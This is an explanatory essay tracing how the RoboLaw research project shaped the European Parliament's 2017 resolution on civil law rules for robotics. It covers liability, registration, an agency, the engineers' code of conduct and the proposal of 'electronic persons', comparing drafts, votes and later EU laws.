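# RoboLaw's influence on the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics

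## What RoboLaw was and how its work reached the Legal Affairs Committee

RoboLaw was a research project on the law and ethics of robotics, partly funded by the European Union from 2012 to 2014. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, coordinated it. Its main output was a set of recommendations for lawmakers, "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics", published on 22 September 2014. Two days later, the project presented its work to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. In January 2015 the committee decided to set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member from the Socialists and Democrats group, became its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the votes. On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament adopted an amended version of her report as a resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics. In it, Parliament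 asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation on liability for damage caused by robots. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for that damage themselves, which became the most disputed part of the text.

Sant'Anna has credited one of its researchers with starting the process that led to the resolution. The dates are consistent with this claim, and Delvaux's words partly support it. But the committee also heard other experts and had other studies available, so it is unclear how much RoboLaw influenced it.

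### The project and its method

RoboLaw's full title was "Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe: Robotics Facing Law and Ethics". Erica Palmerini of Sant'Anna coordinated the project, and the partners were Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading in Britain, Humboldt University of Berlin and Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU). According to LMU's *Project Description*, work began on 1 March 2012 and was to last 24 months. Tilburg University's *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe* gives an end date of 30 June 2014, about four months later than planned.

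RoboLaw's budget was about €1.9 million, of which the Commission contributed €1,497,966, according to LMU's page. Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), a reprint from The Economist, slightly understates the Commission's share at €1.4 million.

The demand for the research came largely from the people who build robots. Researchers and manufacturers complained that they could not judge their own risks and duties until somebody worked out how existing law applied to their machines, according to the *Final Report Summary*, the project's closing account in CORDIS, the Commission's research database. The team of lawyers, philosophers and engineers also held three meetings with outsiders, including insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots, and associations of self-described cyborgs.

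Andrea Bertolini, a private lawyer at Sant'Anna and one of the project's researchers, described its method in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). He pointed out that "robot" is a word from science fiction with no technical meaning in engineering or law. A robotic hand and a driverless car have too little in common for one code to suit both, so RoboLaw gave up on a general definition and judged each application separately. For each one, engineers described the technology, philosophers identified the ethical problems, and lawyers asked whether the current rules would in practice make the device safer, whether they would stop anyone from building it, and how they would affect fundamental rights.

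Bertolini's argument for this approach starts from the observation that a robot is never unregulated. If one injures someone, a judge must decide the case under existing law, and the decision will affect what manufacturers do next. Leaving the law unchanged is therefore also a policy, and it can be a bad one. His example was the robotic prosthesis. The market is small and research is expensive, so a company that must pay for every injury its product causes may never develop the product. Amputees would then go without a device that could change their lives, and Bertolini thought the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities gave lawmakers a ground for treating such devices more favourably. He also doubted that heavy liability always makes products safer, and cited a US law that shields aircraft makers from some lawsuits, after which accidents did not increase. That is a single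 before-and-after comparison from another industry, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The Guidelines cover four applications, and CORDIS records who studied which:

- **Automated cars** (Tilburg). The main legal question was whether product liability would delay their arrival on the market. The researchers found this "a distinct possibility".
- **Surgical robots** (Sant'Anna and LMU). EU rules on medical devices checked the machine but ignored the surgeon's ability to use it. The researchers proposed special training and a European certificate, with a final exam.
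- **Prostheses** (Sant'Anna). These are products in law, but they also become part of someone's body, and later versions might exceed what a natural limb can do.
- **Care robots** (Sant'Anna). Machines that feed, bathe or remind elderly and disabled people might help them live better, or might leave them isolated and dependent on a device.

Bertolini wrote that the group considered novelty and social impact in making the choice, but also what its own engineers knew about, and so it left out drones, which the resolution later covered.

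### Legal personality and liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. People have it from birth. The law also gives it to bodies such as companies, so a company can own a building, sign a contract or pay damages out of its own funds. RoboLaw's survey of existing law found that robots had this capacity in none of the jurisdictions it studied. All of them treated robots as tools and held people responsible for what robots did. The researchers added that a legislature could change this, since the law decides who counts as a person. The legislature would have to set up a way to register robots, allow them to own property and decide who speaks for them in court.

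Liability rules determine who pays for damage. Under fault liability, the victim has to show that somebody was careless, for instance that the owner could have foreseen what the robot would do and prevented it. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove the damage and its cause.

Throughout this period, the EU applied a version of strict liability to defective products under Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985. A producer had to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product. The victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product was defective if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The producer could avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect.

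Robots make this proof harder. A robot's behaviour may depend on its hardware, its sensors, its surroundings and software that keeps learning after the sale. CORDIS notes that a victim may struggle to connect the damage to anything a particular person did. The researchers saw a dilemma for lawmakers, since heavy liability encourages safety and public trust but can deter companies, while light liability encourages experiments but leaves injured people worse off.

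### What the Parliament could ask for

The European Parliament votes on EU laws, but with few exceptions only the Commission can propose them. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the Parliament to request a proposal by a majority of all its members, not just those voting. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. A resolution of this kind has political force but creates no obligations for robot makers or owners.

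RoboLaw had promised its recommendations to the Commission, so its work reached the Parliament somewhat indirectly. In July 2016, Delvaux said that RoboLaw was meant to supply the Commission with guidelines, whereas her report would state the Parliament's own position.

### From the Guidelines to the plenary vote

On 24 September 2014, the committee held a workshop on upcoming issues of EU law. Bertolini and Palmerini wrote a paper for it, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe" (the 2014 briefing). The paper dealt mostly with liability and technical standards and mentioned legal personality for robots as an option. The committee decided to set up the working group on 20 January 2015.

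The working group had members from every political group, according to EuropaWire (2015), which published an interview with Delvaux that April. It was meant to run for at least a year and work with outside experts, the Commission and other parliamentary committees. Its mission, according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* page, was to inform members and "pave the way" for civil law rules. The page lists meetings in March, June and September 2016.

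During this work, on 21 April 2016, RoboLaw's Bertolini spoke about liability and risk management at a public hearing of the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) (Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School, *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee*, 2016). Delvaux's draft report is dated 31 May 2016, less than six weeks later.

Six other committees then gave opinions, on subjects from employment to transport, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files. Parltrack also lists 926 amendments in the dossier. Delvaux had expected her committee to vote at the end of October, but it voted on 12 January 2017. It approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

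Parliament adopted the resolution in plenary on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. These figures come from the minutes, which the Official Journal printed with every member's name (in the Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017)), and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the same ones. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats the error. The 451 votes come from a separate ballot on the word "strictly" in a recital about who can be liable for a robot's acts. That result is two lines above the final vote in the table, so somebody probably copied the wrong line.

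The correction changes how secure the majority looks. Article 225 required 376 votes in a chamber of 751 seats, and the resolution received 20 more than that. Among the Liberals, 43 members voted against and 10 in favour, and most of the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained. The shadow rapporteurs, who had followed the file for the other groups, also split. Two of the five voted in favour, one voted against, one abstained, and the fifth does not appear in the roll call. Although the resolution passed, Delvaux tweeted that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate", according to Agence Europe.

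### Did RoboLaw prompt the working group?

In March 2016, Sant'Anna's Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School announced that Bertolini, its scientific coordinator, would appear at the hearing. In the announcement, *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), the school claimed that his earlier appearance in September 2014 had "triggered an intense political debate" and led to a new parliamentary "Committee" on robotics. The school was an interested party, and it exaggerated at least the last point, since the new body was a working group inside an existing committee.

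The best independent support is from Delvaux. Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, asked her how her draft report related to the Guidelines. She replied that RoboLaw's results "laid the cornerstone of our work". She had learned of the project at a workshop in autumn 2014, found it inspiring, and thought "it would have been a shame not to react". Delvaux had entered the Parliament only that year, after working as a classics teacher and then a government minister, and she told Weng that she was no scientist, so the workshop plausibly shaped how she saw the subject.

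Still, she was answering a question that had already named the project, which made it easy to compliment, and she did not say that the workshop led to the committee's decision. In the April 2015 interview, much closer to the event, she gave EuropaWire other reasons for acting: the need for European standards, liability, data protection and protection against hacking, and the fear that robots from the United States, China, Korea and Japan would take over the European market. RoboLaw does not come up in that interview. Somebody had also put robotics on the programme of a workshop about upcoming legal issues before Bertolini spoke there, which suggests that he was not the only source of the interest.

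My reading of this evidence would be too generous to Sant'Anna if it went beyond influence on the rapporteur.

RoboLaw very probably shaped Delvaux's approach from the start. It may also have prompted the committee to create the group, but the only evidence for this is the order of events and Sant'Anna's own account.

The Parliament publicized the connection afterwards. Its video about the report was titled "RoboLaw: Regulating robotics" and featured Delvaux, Bertolini and Palmerini, according to the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Watch "RoboLaw"* (2017).

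Parliament had other sources besides RoboLaw. Its technology assessment unit, STOA, produced a foresight study in 2016 on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical parts. Members of other committees also used it, and one amendment on Parltrack cites it for an estimate that digital technology could add €1.25 trillion in value to European manufacturing by 2025. The Legal Affairs Committee also received a study from the French lawyer Nathalie Nevejans in October 2016, after the draft report but before the votes. She rejected legal personality for robots and in 2018 initiated the open letter against it. The resolution's opening citations include the STOA study and Directive 85/374/EEC, but not RoboLaw.

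## Liability, registration, an agency and a code of conduct: the resolution compared with RoboLaw

Delvaux's draft report of May 2016 contains sentences that RoboLaw's researchers had already written, and most of them survived in some form in the resolution. But the Parliament mostly went against the project's advice on the bigger choices, such as whether to define robots or create an agency for them. It is harder to say whether the Parliament followed RoboLaw on liability, because its position changed between the draft and the final text.

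Near-verbatim matches between the resolution and RoboLaw are hard to explain without copying, either from RoboLaw or from a shared source. The same idea in different words is weaker evidence, and any lawyer working on robots might have reached some of the shared points independently.

### Near-verbatim passages

The longest passage matching RoboLaw's work is recital U of the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). In their closing account on CORDIS, RoboLaw's researchers wrote that robots cannot themselves be liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties". Manufacturers, owners or users could be liable if the cause could be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behaviour. They could also be strictly liable, for example if the robot counted as a "dangerous object" or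 fell under product liability rules. Delvaux's recital makes the same points in the same order, with the same three possible defendants and the same two examples.

This became recital AD of the resolution, which omits the two examples and adds a fourth possible defendant, the operator, as a committee amendment had proposed.

Paragraph 10 of the draft report also follows its source, the CORDIS passage on intellectual property, almost word for word. Both start by stating that "there are no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics". The researchers were more cautious about what followed from this, reporting that a "first scan" of existing law showed no obvious difficulties, whereas Delvaux wrote that existing law "can be readily applied". They had also asked how the copyright test of an "own intellectual creation" could work for something a computer produced. Delvaux instead asked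 the Commission to draw up criteria. Amendments on Parltrack show that some members objected because in continental Europe the test depends on the author's personality, and a robot has none. The resolution omits the request but keeps the first sentence, in paragraph 18.

The third match comes from the 2014 briefing, which the Parliament printed in *Upcoming issues of EU law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014), a collection of the workshop's papers. Bertolini wrote the briefing's section on robotic surgery. RoboLaw's researchers had learned from interviews with doctors that any surgeon with access to a robot could operate with it, whatever their experience. In the United States, plaintiffs had filed many lawsuits accusing Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robot, of not training surgeons properly. Bertolini therefore wanted the EU to define the "minimal professional requirements"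 for using such a machine.

Paragraph 17 of the draft refers to "minimum professional requirements" and gives the same two purposes, the "highest degree of professional competence" and the protection of patients' health, in almost the same words. Delvaux left out Bertolini's proposed certificate and the refresher courses surgeons would need to keep it valid.

This passage is the strongest evidence of influence among the three because Bertolini wrote the original for the committee, although it is shorter than recital U. The other two come from RoboLaw's survey of existing law, which the drafters would have had to find or be given. In the explanatory statement to her draft, Delvaux acknowledged that experts had made "important contributions which are included in this resolution", but she did not name them.

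### Weaker resemblances

Bertolini and the resolution both recommended black boxes, but the idea reached the resolution by a different route. In the 2014 briefing, Bertolini recommended recorders for care robots so that a victim could find out what the robot had registered and chosen before an accident. He also wanted patients to have access to the data surgical robots already record. Delvaux's draft did not mention black boxes. They appear in amendment 165 on Parltrack, whose author wanted people to understand the decisions of intelligent machines and did not mention lawsuits. The idea then went from the amendment into paragraph 12 of the resolution.

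The reference to Article 4 of the UN disability convention in paragraph 40 of the resolution was not in the draft either. Bertolini had used the article to argue for lighter liability for prostheses, but the Parliament cited it only to support developing assistive technology, which the article already requires of the EU. This is common ground, as is compulsory insurance backed by a fund. Car insurance in Europe already works that way, and Delvaux gave it as her model.

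The arguments about foreign competition are more alike. Bertolini warned the committee in 2014 that robots would arrive in Europe anyway, and that if Europe was slow, they would follow the standards and values of countries like China or South Korea. Delvaux wrote in recital K that Europe should not be "forced to adopt and live with standards set by others". The idea is the same, but politicians express it about many technologies.

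### Who should pay for the damage

In his section on liability in the 2014 briefing, Bertolini started from the two purposes of liability law, which are to make companies careful and to compensate victims. He thought the 1985 product liability directive served neither well. It had not noticeably improved safety, and lawsuits over a product's design were so costly and uncertain that some victims never sued. The threat of such lawsuits could also keep useful machines off the market. He proposed dealing with safety and compensation separately.

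For safety, he relied on the European standards organisations, such as CEN and CENELEC. They would write narrow requirements for each class of device, such as artificial arms, and update them often. Producers would have to comply before selling a device. The existing rules were too broad, since the directive on medical devices covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons.

Once safety was ensured, compensation no longer had to come from a lawsuit against the producer. It could come from insurance or from a no-fault fund, which pays the victim once it is clear that the fund covers that kind of accident. Nobody has to prove a defect, and the victim is paid sooner, though usually less. The law could also exempt the producer from liability, but that alone would leave the victim with nothing. Or it could cap what the producer pays, though a cap low enough to make much difference would leave victims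 undercompensated.

Bertolini combined these tools differently for each machine:

- **Driverless cars.** The owner would have to buy insurance. The producer of a certified car could be exempt, because otherwise the insurer would simply sue the producer to get its money back.
- **Prostheses.** There are too few users for a normal insurance market, so he preferred a public or subsidised no-fault fund, with contributions from producers.
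- **Surgical robots.** The patient would sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a failure of the machine, and the hospital could then sue the producer.

The weak point is that producers may be less careful once victims can no longer sue them. Bertolini relied on the technical standards to prevent this, and on producers' concern for their reputation, which he expected to work in competitive markets. But the market for robotic prostheses may be too small to be very competitive.

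Delvaux's draft report took almost the opposite approach. Paragraph 27 made strict liability the rule for robots in general. If a delivery robot swerved and knocked over a cyclist, she would have had to show only that it hit her, whereas the 1985 directive requires her to show that the robot was defective.

Another paragraph, which Parliament kept in the resolution, said that, except in cases of damage to property, the law must not limit compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the damage. This is hard to reconcile with Bertolini's caps and with funds that pay less than a court would award. A legislator could still defend them on other grounds, such as the needs of disabled people.

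Paragraph 53 of the resolution leaves the Commission to choose, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and a risk management approach, which places liability on whoever can best minimise the risk and deal with its effects. In the cyclist's case, that might be the company that runs the delivery service, because it chooses the routes and can insure the whole fleet. It would then pay even if nobody there had been careless.

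A law can combine strict liability with risk management, since neither depends on negligence. Strict liability determines what the victim has to prove, and risk management determines who pays. Delvaux came close to this combination in recital P of her draft, which suggested strict liability "based on who is best placed to insure". That phrase is missing from the resolution.

Bertolini may not have prompted the change. He spoke to the committee about liability and risk management in April 2016, but Delvaux's draft, dated after that hearing, still made strict liability the rule. His earlier proposals for hospitals and car owners do follow the same logic, though they don't use the name.

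It is unclear who proposed the new wording, and Bertolini's influence on it is plausible but unproven. The committee adopted 64 compromise amendments, according to Gènéthique's *European Parliament*, a page on a bioethics advocacy site, and compromises usually merge proposals from several members. Some members had their own reasons to avoid a firm rule. One amendment on Parltrack cites robotics researchers and innovators who thought it might be too early for any liability framework. Delvaux came to present the issue as a choice between strict liability and "risk-based management", according to an undated account of a European Parliament discussion.

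### Definition, register and agency

RoboLaw had given up on a general definition of "robot", and in the 2014 briefing Bertolini told the committee why the obvious criteria fail. Autonomy, for instance, does not separate robots from cash machines, which also work unattended and deal with people. He suggested classifying machines by features such as their function and surroundings, and he dismissed a single code for robots as "a mere science fiction exercise". He still held this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, his 2020 study for the European Parliament, which lists the abbreviation "CbC", for "Class-of-applications-by-Class-of-applications".

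The resolution's first request is nevertheless for common EU definitions. A smart robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its environment, have at least a minor physical support and not be alive in the biological sense. The ability to learn would be optional. Requiring a physical support excludes pure software, which RoboLaw had included.

The criterion about biological life resembles RoboLaw's wording. According to CORDIS, the project's working definition for its survey of existing law described robots as constructed systems that are "not alive in the biological sense". A committee amendment uses exactly the same phrase, but other writers on robot law also used it, so the member who proposed the amendment need not have read RoboLaw.

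The draft and the resolution both have separate passages on cars, drones, care robots, medical robots and human enhancement. But the Parliament also wanted a general framework, in the form of a directive on robotics, which Bertolini had advised against. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, was against a general framework too, arguing that a single approach would not work for technologies with such different risks, according to EUbusiness. It also opposed compulsory insurance for all robots, because insurers did not yet have enough claims data.

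Bertolini and Palmerini had not asked the committee for a robot agency or a general register. They wanted to leave the technical work to existing standards bodies. However, Palmerini wrote that such bodies are largely private and deal with safety, and she questioned whether they would put constitutional values ahead of their own interests. She therefore thought that matters such as liability and privacy could call for binding EU rules.

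Delvaux wanted an agency to advise public authorities and run a register that would make robots traceable and show who was financially responsible for them. The proposal met resistance in the committee. Parltrack lists six amendments to the agency paragraph that have no replacement text, which suggests that they were meant to delete it. Another amendment would have placed the agency's headquarters in Greece. Delvaux had also stated that her proposal would have no financial implications, even though it asked for an agency with its own budget and staff. The resolution acknowledges that a new agency would have financial implications.

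By February 2017 several of the requests were weaker or gone:

| Subject | Draft report, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict liability "as a rule" | Commission to choose between strict liability and risk management |
| Robots that learn | More autonomy means less responsibility for other parties | More autonomy means more responsibility for the robot's trainer |
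| Definition | One, for smart robots | Several, including autonomous systems |
| Register | For advanced robots, run by the agency | Only "where relevant and necessary", and perhaps run by an agency |
| Agency | "Calls for the creation" | Commission to "consider the designation" |
| Copyright in works by robots | Commission to draw up criteria | No request |
| Companies' use of robots | Duty to disclose numbers and savings | No request |

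Even the Parliament's own political groups could miss the difference. On the day of the vote, Greens/EFA announced in a press release, *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), that the Parliament had "called for the creation" of an agency.

### The charter and the code of conduct

Palmerini, who wrote the part of the 2014 briefing on codes of conduct, noted that voluntary rules give companies little legal certainty, and that rules that have to suit many legal systems end up either vague or purely technical. But she recommended the Nanocode as a model. This was a voluntary code for nanotechnology research that the Commission had issued in 2008.

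The code for robotics engineers in the annex to Delvaux's draft is voluntary too, and it appears to borrow directly from the Nanocode. Both contain principles called precaution, inclusiveness and accountability, and their sentences on precaution are almost identical. The committee may have got the idea from Palmerini or from STOA, which helped to draw up the charter according to recital W of the resolution. STOA received this credit only after the draft. Even the committee's version of 27 January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), lacked the citation of STOA's study that now stands at the head of the resolution.

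The charter as a whole is more general than RoboLaw's work on ethics. RoboLaw examined how a particular machine would affect the people who depend on it. The charter starts from four principles for all robots: they should act in people's interests, do no harm, leave people free to make informed decisions, and bring benefits that are fairly distributed. Its "licences" are lists of advice and prohibitions. Designers should build in kill switches and make sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot, and users may not turn one into a weapon. The charter also calls for case-by-case adjustments, however, so the contrast with RoboLaw is not complete.

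The Parliament wrote in the annex that the framework resulted from consultation with a "European-wide research and development project dedicated to robotics and neuroscience". This is probably not RoboLaw, which had ended in 2014. Amendment 153 on Parltrack is a request for the Commission to create a project on exactly these two subjects.

### What became of the requests

The Commission replied to the resolution in 2017, in a document that Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, but never proposed the directive on robotics. Later EU laws address some of the same issues, mostly for AI rather than robots.

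The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the register and the agency that the resolution proposed. It provides for an EU database where companies register each type of high-risk AI system, rather than each machine, and the database is not linked to compensation. The duty to register applies to sensitive uses such as recruitment, but not to AI in medical devices or machinery, so a surgical robot would not normally appear in the database. The AI Office, also created in 2024, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and mainly supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, much like the black box that the resolution proposed.

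The work on the 2017 resolution has a documented link to the Parliament's later work on AI. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it referred to resolutions that the Parliament had adopted in October 2020. One of these dealt with civil liability for AI, and its draft (European Parliament, 2020) cites a STOA briefing and Nevejans's study for the Legal Affairs Committee, both from 2016. This does not show that the database or the AI Office came from the 2017 work, and no clear evidence connects either of them to RoboLaw.

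In its 2020 resolution on liability, the Parliament also made the choice it had left open three years earlier, asking for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, together with compulsory insurance. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would instead have kept fault as the basis for liability and made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

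A proposal from the same day in 2022 did become law, as the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The Legal Affairs Committee and the internal market committee shared the work on it (European Parliament, 2023). The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This addresses the difficulty of proving a case involving a machine that learns, which RoboLaw and the Parliament had both described. But the directive still requires a defect, and it creates neither compulsory insurance nor a fund.

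After the Commission announced the withdrawal, Bertolini (2025) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, and argued that a single operator should be strictly liable for high-risk systems. This proposal combines the two options that the Parliament had presented as alternatives in 2017.

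## Electronic personhood: from the 2014 briefing to the resolution

In September 2014, Bertolini suggested to the Legal Affairs Committee that the law might treat some care robots much as it treats companies. Less than two years later, Delvaux asked the Commission in her draft report to study a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Paragraph 59(f) of the resolution contains a weaker version of her request. Both proposals involve giving the robot its own money and protecting the people behind it. Bertolini thought a robot's abilities were the wrong reason to give it the status, while Delvaux based her argument on its autonomy.

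### Robots that go shopping

In their survey of existing law, RoboLaw's researchers discussed legal personality in connection with contracts rather than accidents. Their example on CORDIS was a companion or care robot that helps someone buy food, medicine, newspapers or bus tickets. Existing law treated such a purchase as the act of a human being, but the researchers thought it could be useful for the robot to make legal transactions itself.

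The researchers did not recommend changing this. Of the problems a legislature would have to solve first, registration looked manageable, although a robot would also need a way to prove its registered identity. Property was harder. The researchers expected fewer problems with the detailed rules on contracts, because a programmer could, for instance, make the robot state clearly that it intends to buy something. But contract law also requires people to behave reasonably and fairly, and they did not know whether a robot would ever be able to handle such vague standards.

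Their passage on liability, which Delvaux followed closely in her draft, does not propose making robots liable.

### Bertolini's proposal

Bertolini applied the idea to compensation. In chapter 7 of the 2014 briefing, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues, he discussed robots that look after elderly and disabled people. One of his examples was Robot-Era, an EU-funded project that developed three robots to work together. One helps a person at home, another goes to a shop and buys things, and the third carries the goods between them.

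Nobody can foresee everything such machines will do, and Bertolini expected this to cause two problems. A producer might escape liability through the 1985 directive's exception for undiscoverable defects, and users might struggle to prove that the robot had malfunctioned. Black boxes could help with the evidence. Bertolini added that "in some cases a viable solution" might be to give the robot legal personality.

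The robot would receive its own capital, which it would use to do its work, take on obligations and pay for damage. It could also charge for its services, with part of the fee going to the owner as a dividend and the rest available to pay for damage. Bertolini thought dividing a robot into shares might make its ownership easier to transfer. The law could also let the robot carry out particular transactions, such as a sale.

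Electronic personhood was meant to shield the people behind the robot, yet Bertolini also wrote that whoever funded it would ultimately bear the cost of the damage. Both can be true, as they are in a company, where a shareholder can lose the money she invested but the company's creditors cannot normally take her house.

Like a company, a robot could also run out of money and leave its creditors unpaid, a risk Bertolini did not discuss. With a care robot, the creditor might be a visitor whose hip it had broken. Bertolini wanted the robot to have "sufficient economic resources", but he did not suggest an amount or explain who would pay once they ran out.

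Bertolini made clear that giving a robot legal personality would not mean recognising it as an autonomous being. Companies have no minds either, and legislators gave them legal personality because it was useful. In his October 2014 article for Robohub, he added that only "strong autonomy", the ability to decide for oneself and set one's own goals, would force lawmakers to treat a robot as a being with rights and duties. He regarded this as science fiction and as a poor aim for engineers, because people build robots to do what they are told, and a robot that could refuse to help would not serve that purpose.

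Bertolini conceded at the end of the passage that insurance could achieve some of the same results. The briefing's executive summary omits this. It mentions insurance for driverless cars, a no-fault scheme for prostheses and, for personal robots, possible recognition as a legal person, "like for a corporation". A committee member who read only the summary would not have learned that insurance was also an alternative for care robots.

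### Bertolini's idea or RoboLaw's?

There is little evidence that the whole project held this position. Palmerini, the coordinator, wrote other chapters of the briefing but not this one. Bertolini cited the Guidelines in his sections on cars, prostheses and surgical robots, but the only footnote to the passage on legal personality cites a legal dictionary.

A month after the Guidelines were published, he did include legal personality for robot companions in his Robohub summary of them. But that summary is his own account, and a different researcher, Nocco, wrote the Guidelines' chapter on care robots.

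Others considered the status for a different reason. In *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, an Italian review of the Guidelines, Marini (2015) suggested that robots with cognitive abilities might come to be recognised as legal persons because their behaviour is unpredictable. The review cited a July 2015 experiment at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, in which a robot called Nao solved a logic puzzle meant to test self-awareness. Solving one puzzle is weak evidence of self-awareness, and Bertolini's proposal would work just as well for a robot without it.

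### What changed between the draft and the resolution

Delvaux's reasoning was closer to Marini's. In recital S of the European Parliament's draft report, she argued that the more autonomous robots are, the less they resemble simple tools in somebody's hands. She wanted new rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it does. In recital T she asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or needed a category of their own. Bertolini had told the committee to set aside such questions about what a robot is.

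The solutions in paragraph 31 of her draft look more like his. She suggested a compensation fund that could also receive payments for a robot's services, limited liability for the people involved, a public register linking each robot to its fund and, last on the list, electronic personhood.

The Parliament kept the list in paragraph 59 of the resolution but changed three of its points considerably:

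| Point | Draft report, paragraph 31 | Resolution, paragraph 59 |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Fund | Pays for uninsured damage, and can also take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services | Pays for uninsured damage; no mention of other income |
| (c) Limited liability | Available if the robot has a fund; claims for property damage cannot exceed the fund, but other claims can | Available to those who contribute to a fund, and also if they jointly take out insurance; no limit specified |
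| (f) Status | Electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good any damage | "In the long run", electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause" |
| (f) Application | Cases where robots make "smart autonomous decisions" or deal independently with others | "Possibly" cases where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with others |

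The resolution was carelessly edited. Under point (b), the fund would still "not only" pay for uninsured damage, but the second half of the sentence is gone, so it is unclear what else the fund would do. Point (e), on the register, still refers to the limits of the fund's liability for property damage, although point (c) no longer sets any, so it is uncertain whether the Parliament meant to abandon the cap.

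The European Parliament revised the recitals in the same direction as (f). It deleted the list of persons, animals and objects and the reference to rights and duties, and it replaced Delvaux's wording on how to hold a machine responsible with a reference to the liability of "various actors". Paragraph 56 adds that, for now at least, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". Even in the draft, the code for robotics engineers treated humans as the responsible agents.

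Removing the robot's "rights" made the proposal sound less radical but left it incomplete. A company can pay damages because it has the right to own money. An electronic person would need at least that right, and RoboLaw's researchers had named property as a basic requirement for legal personality. Point (f) of the resolution gives the robot a duty to pay without specifying where its money would come from. The compensation fund is the obvious source, but the Parliament did not link the two.

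### An option for the Commission to study

In paragraph 59, the Parliament asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of possible legal solutions when it assesses the impact of a future law. Electronic personhood, in point (f), is the last of the six listed. The paragraph does not make any robot a person, and the Commission could have studied the idea, rejected it and still complied.

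In the annex, which described the directive it wanted, the Parliament asked for compulsory insurance and a fund to cover damage that no insurance pays for. The annex does not mention electronic persons. Neither does the annex to Delvaux's draft, and her explanatory statement gave only insurance and a fund as examples of possible solutions. So even in its stronger form, electronic personhood was never part of the law she asked the Commission to propose.

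### How much of it came from Bertolini?

The most specific overlap between Bertolini and Delvaux is the idea that people would pay a robot for its services and that this income could help cover damage. Both also wanted to limit the liability of the people behind the robot.

Bertolini's robot, however, has an investor who can take dividends, whereas nobody takes a profit from Delvaux's fund, which receives contributions from manufacturers, programmers, owners and users. She also listed the fund separately from electronic personhood, so a legislator could create one without the other. Unlike the passages on liability and surgeons' training, this part of the draft contains no sentence from Bertolini's earlier writing.

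The general idea was also much older than the briefing. According to CORDIS, legal scholars began asking in the 1980s whether intelligent machines would require changes to the law on liability or legal status. Delvaux or her advisers could have found the idea in many places. Bertolini remains a likely source because he presented it to this committee, and because his proposal and the draft share an unusual detail, the robot's earnings. The Parliament then deleted that detail, so the resolution resembles his proposal less than the draft did.

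### Who pays when the fund is too small

Suppose that a care robot leaves a tap running and floods the flat below, causing €80,000 of damage to the neighbour's floors and furniture. The robot's fund contains €50,000. (These numbers are invented.)

Under the draft's capped fund, the neighbour receives €50,000 and bears the remaining €30,000 herself, unless she has home insurance. The manufacturer, programmer, owner and user may all have contributed to the fund, but she cannot claim more from them for damage to her property.

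If insurance covers the whole amount, she receives €80,000. The insurer pays the extra €30,000 and recovers it through the premiums of everyone who insures a robot.

Under Bertolini's proposal, the result would depend on what the owner did with the robot's earnings. If the robot started with €50,000 and kept €8,000 of its fees each year, it would have €82,000 after four years and could pay the neighbour in full. If the owner took all the fees as dividends, the neighbour would again be €30,000 short.

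The result is different if the neighbour slips on the wet floor and her injuries cost €80,000. The fund could not pay €30,000 of that, but the draft did not cap claims for personal injury, so she could claim the rest from whoever was liable for the accident. Under the resolution, the outcome of her claim for the furniture is less clear because of the confusion over the cap.

Making the robot an electronic person would not increase any of these amounts. It would let the neighbour sue the robot itself, which could help if she could not show that anyone else was responsible. Delvaux raised this concern in recital V, where she warned that the traditional rules might not identify anyone who had to pay. But compulsory insurance could also solve that problem if the policy covered all damage by the robot, regardless of who was at fault. Bertolini's remark about insurance therefore removes much of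 the practical case for the new status.

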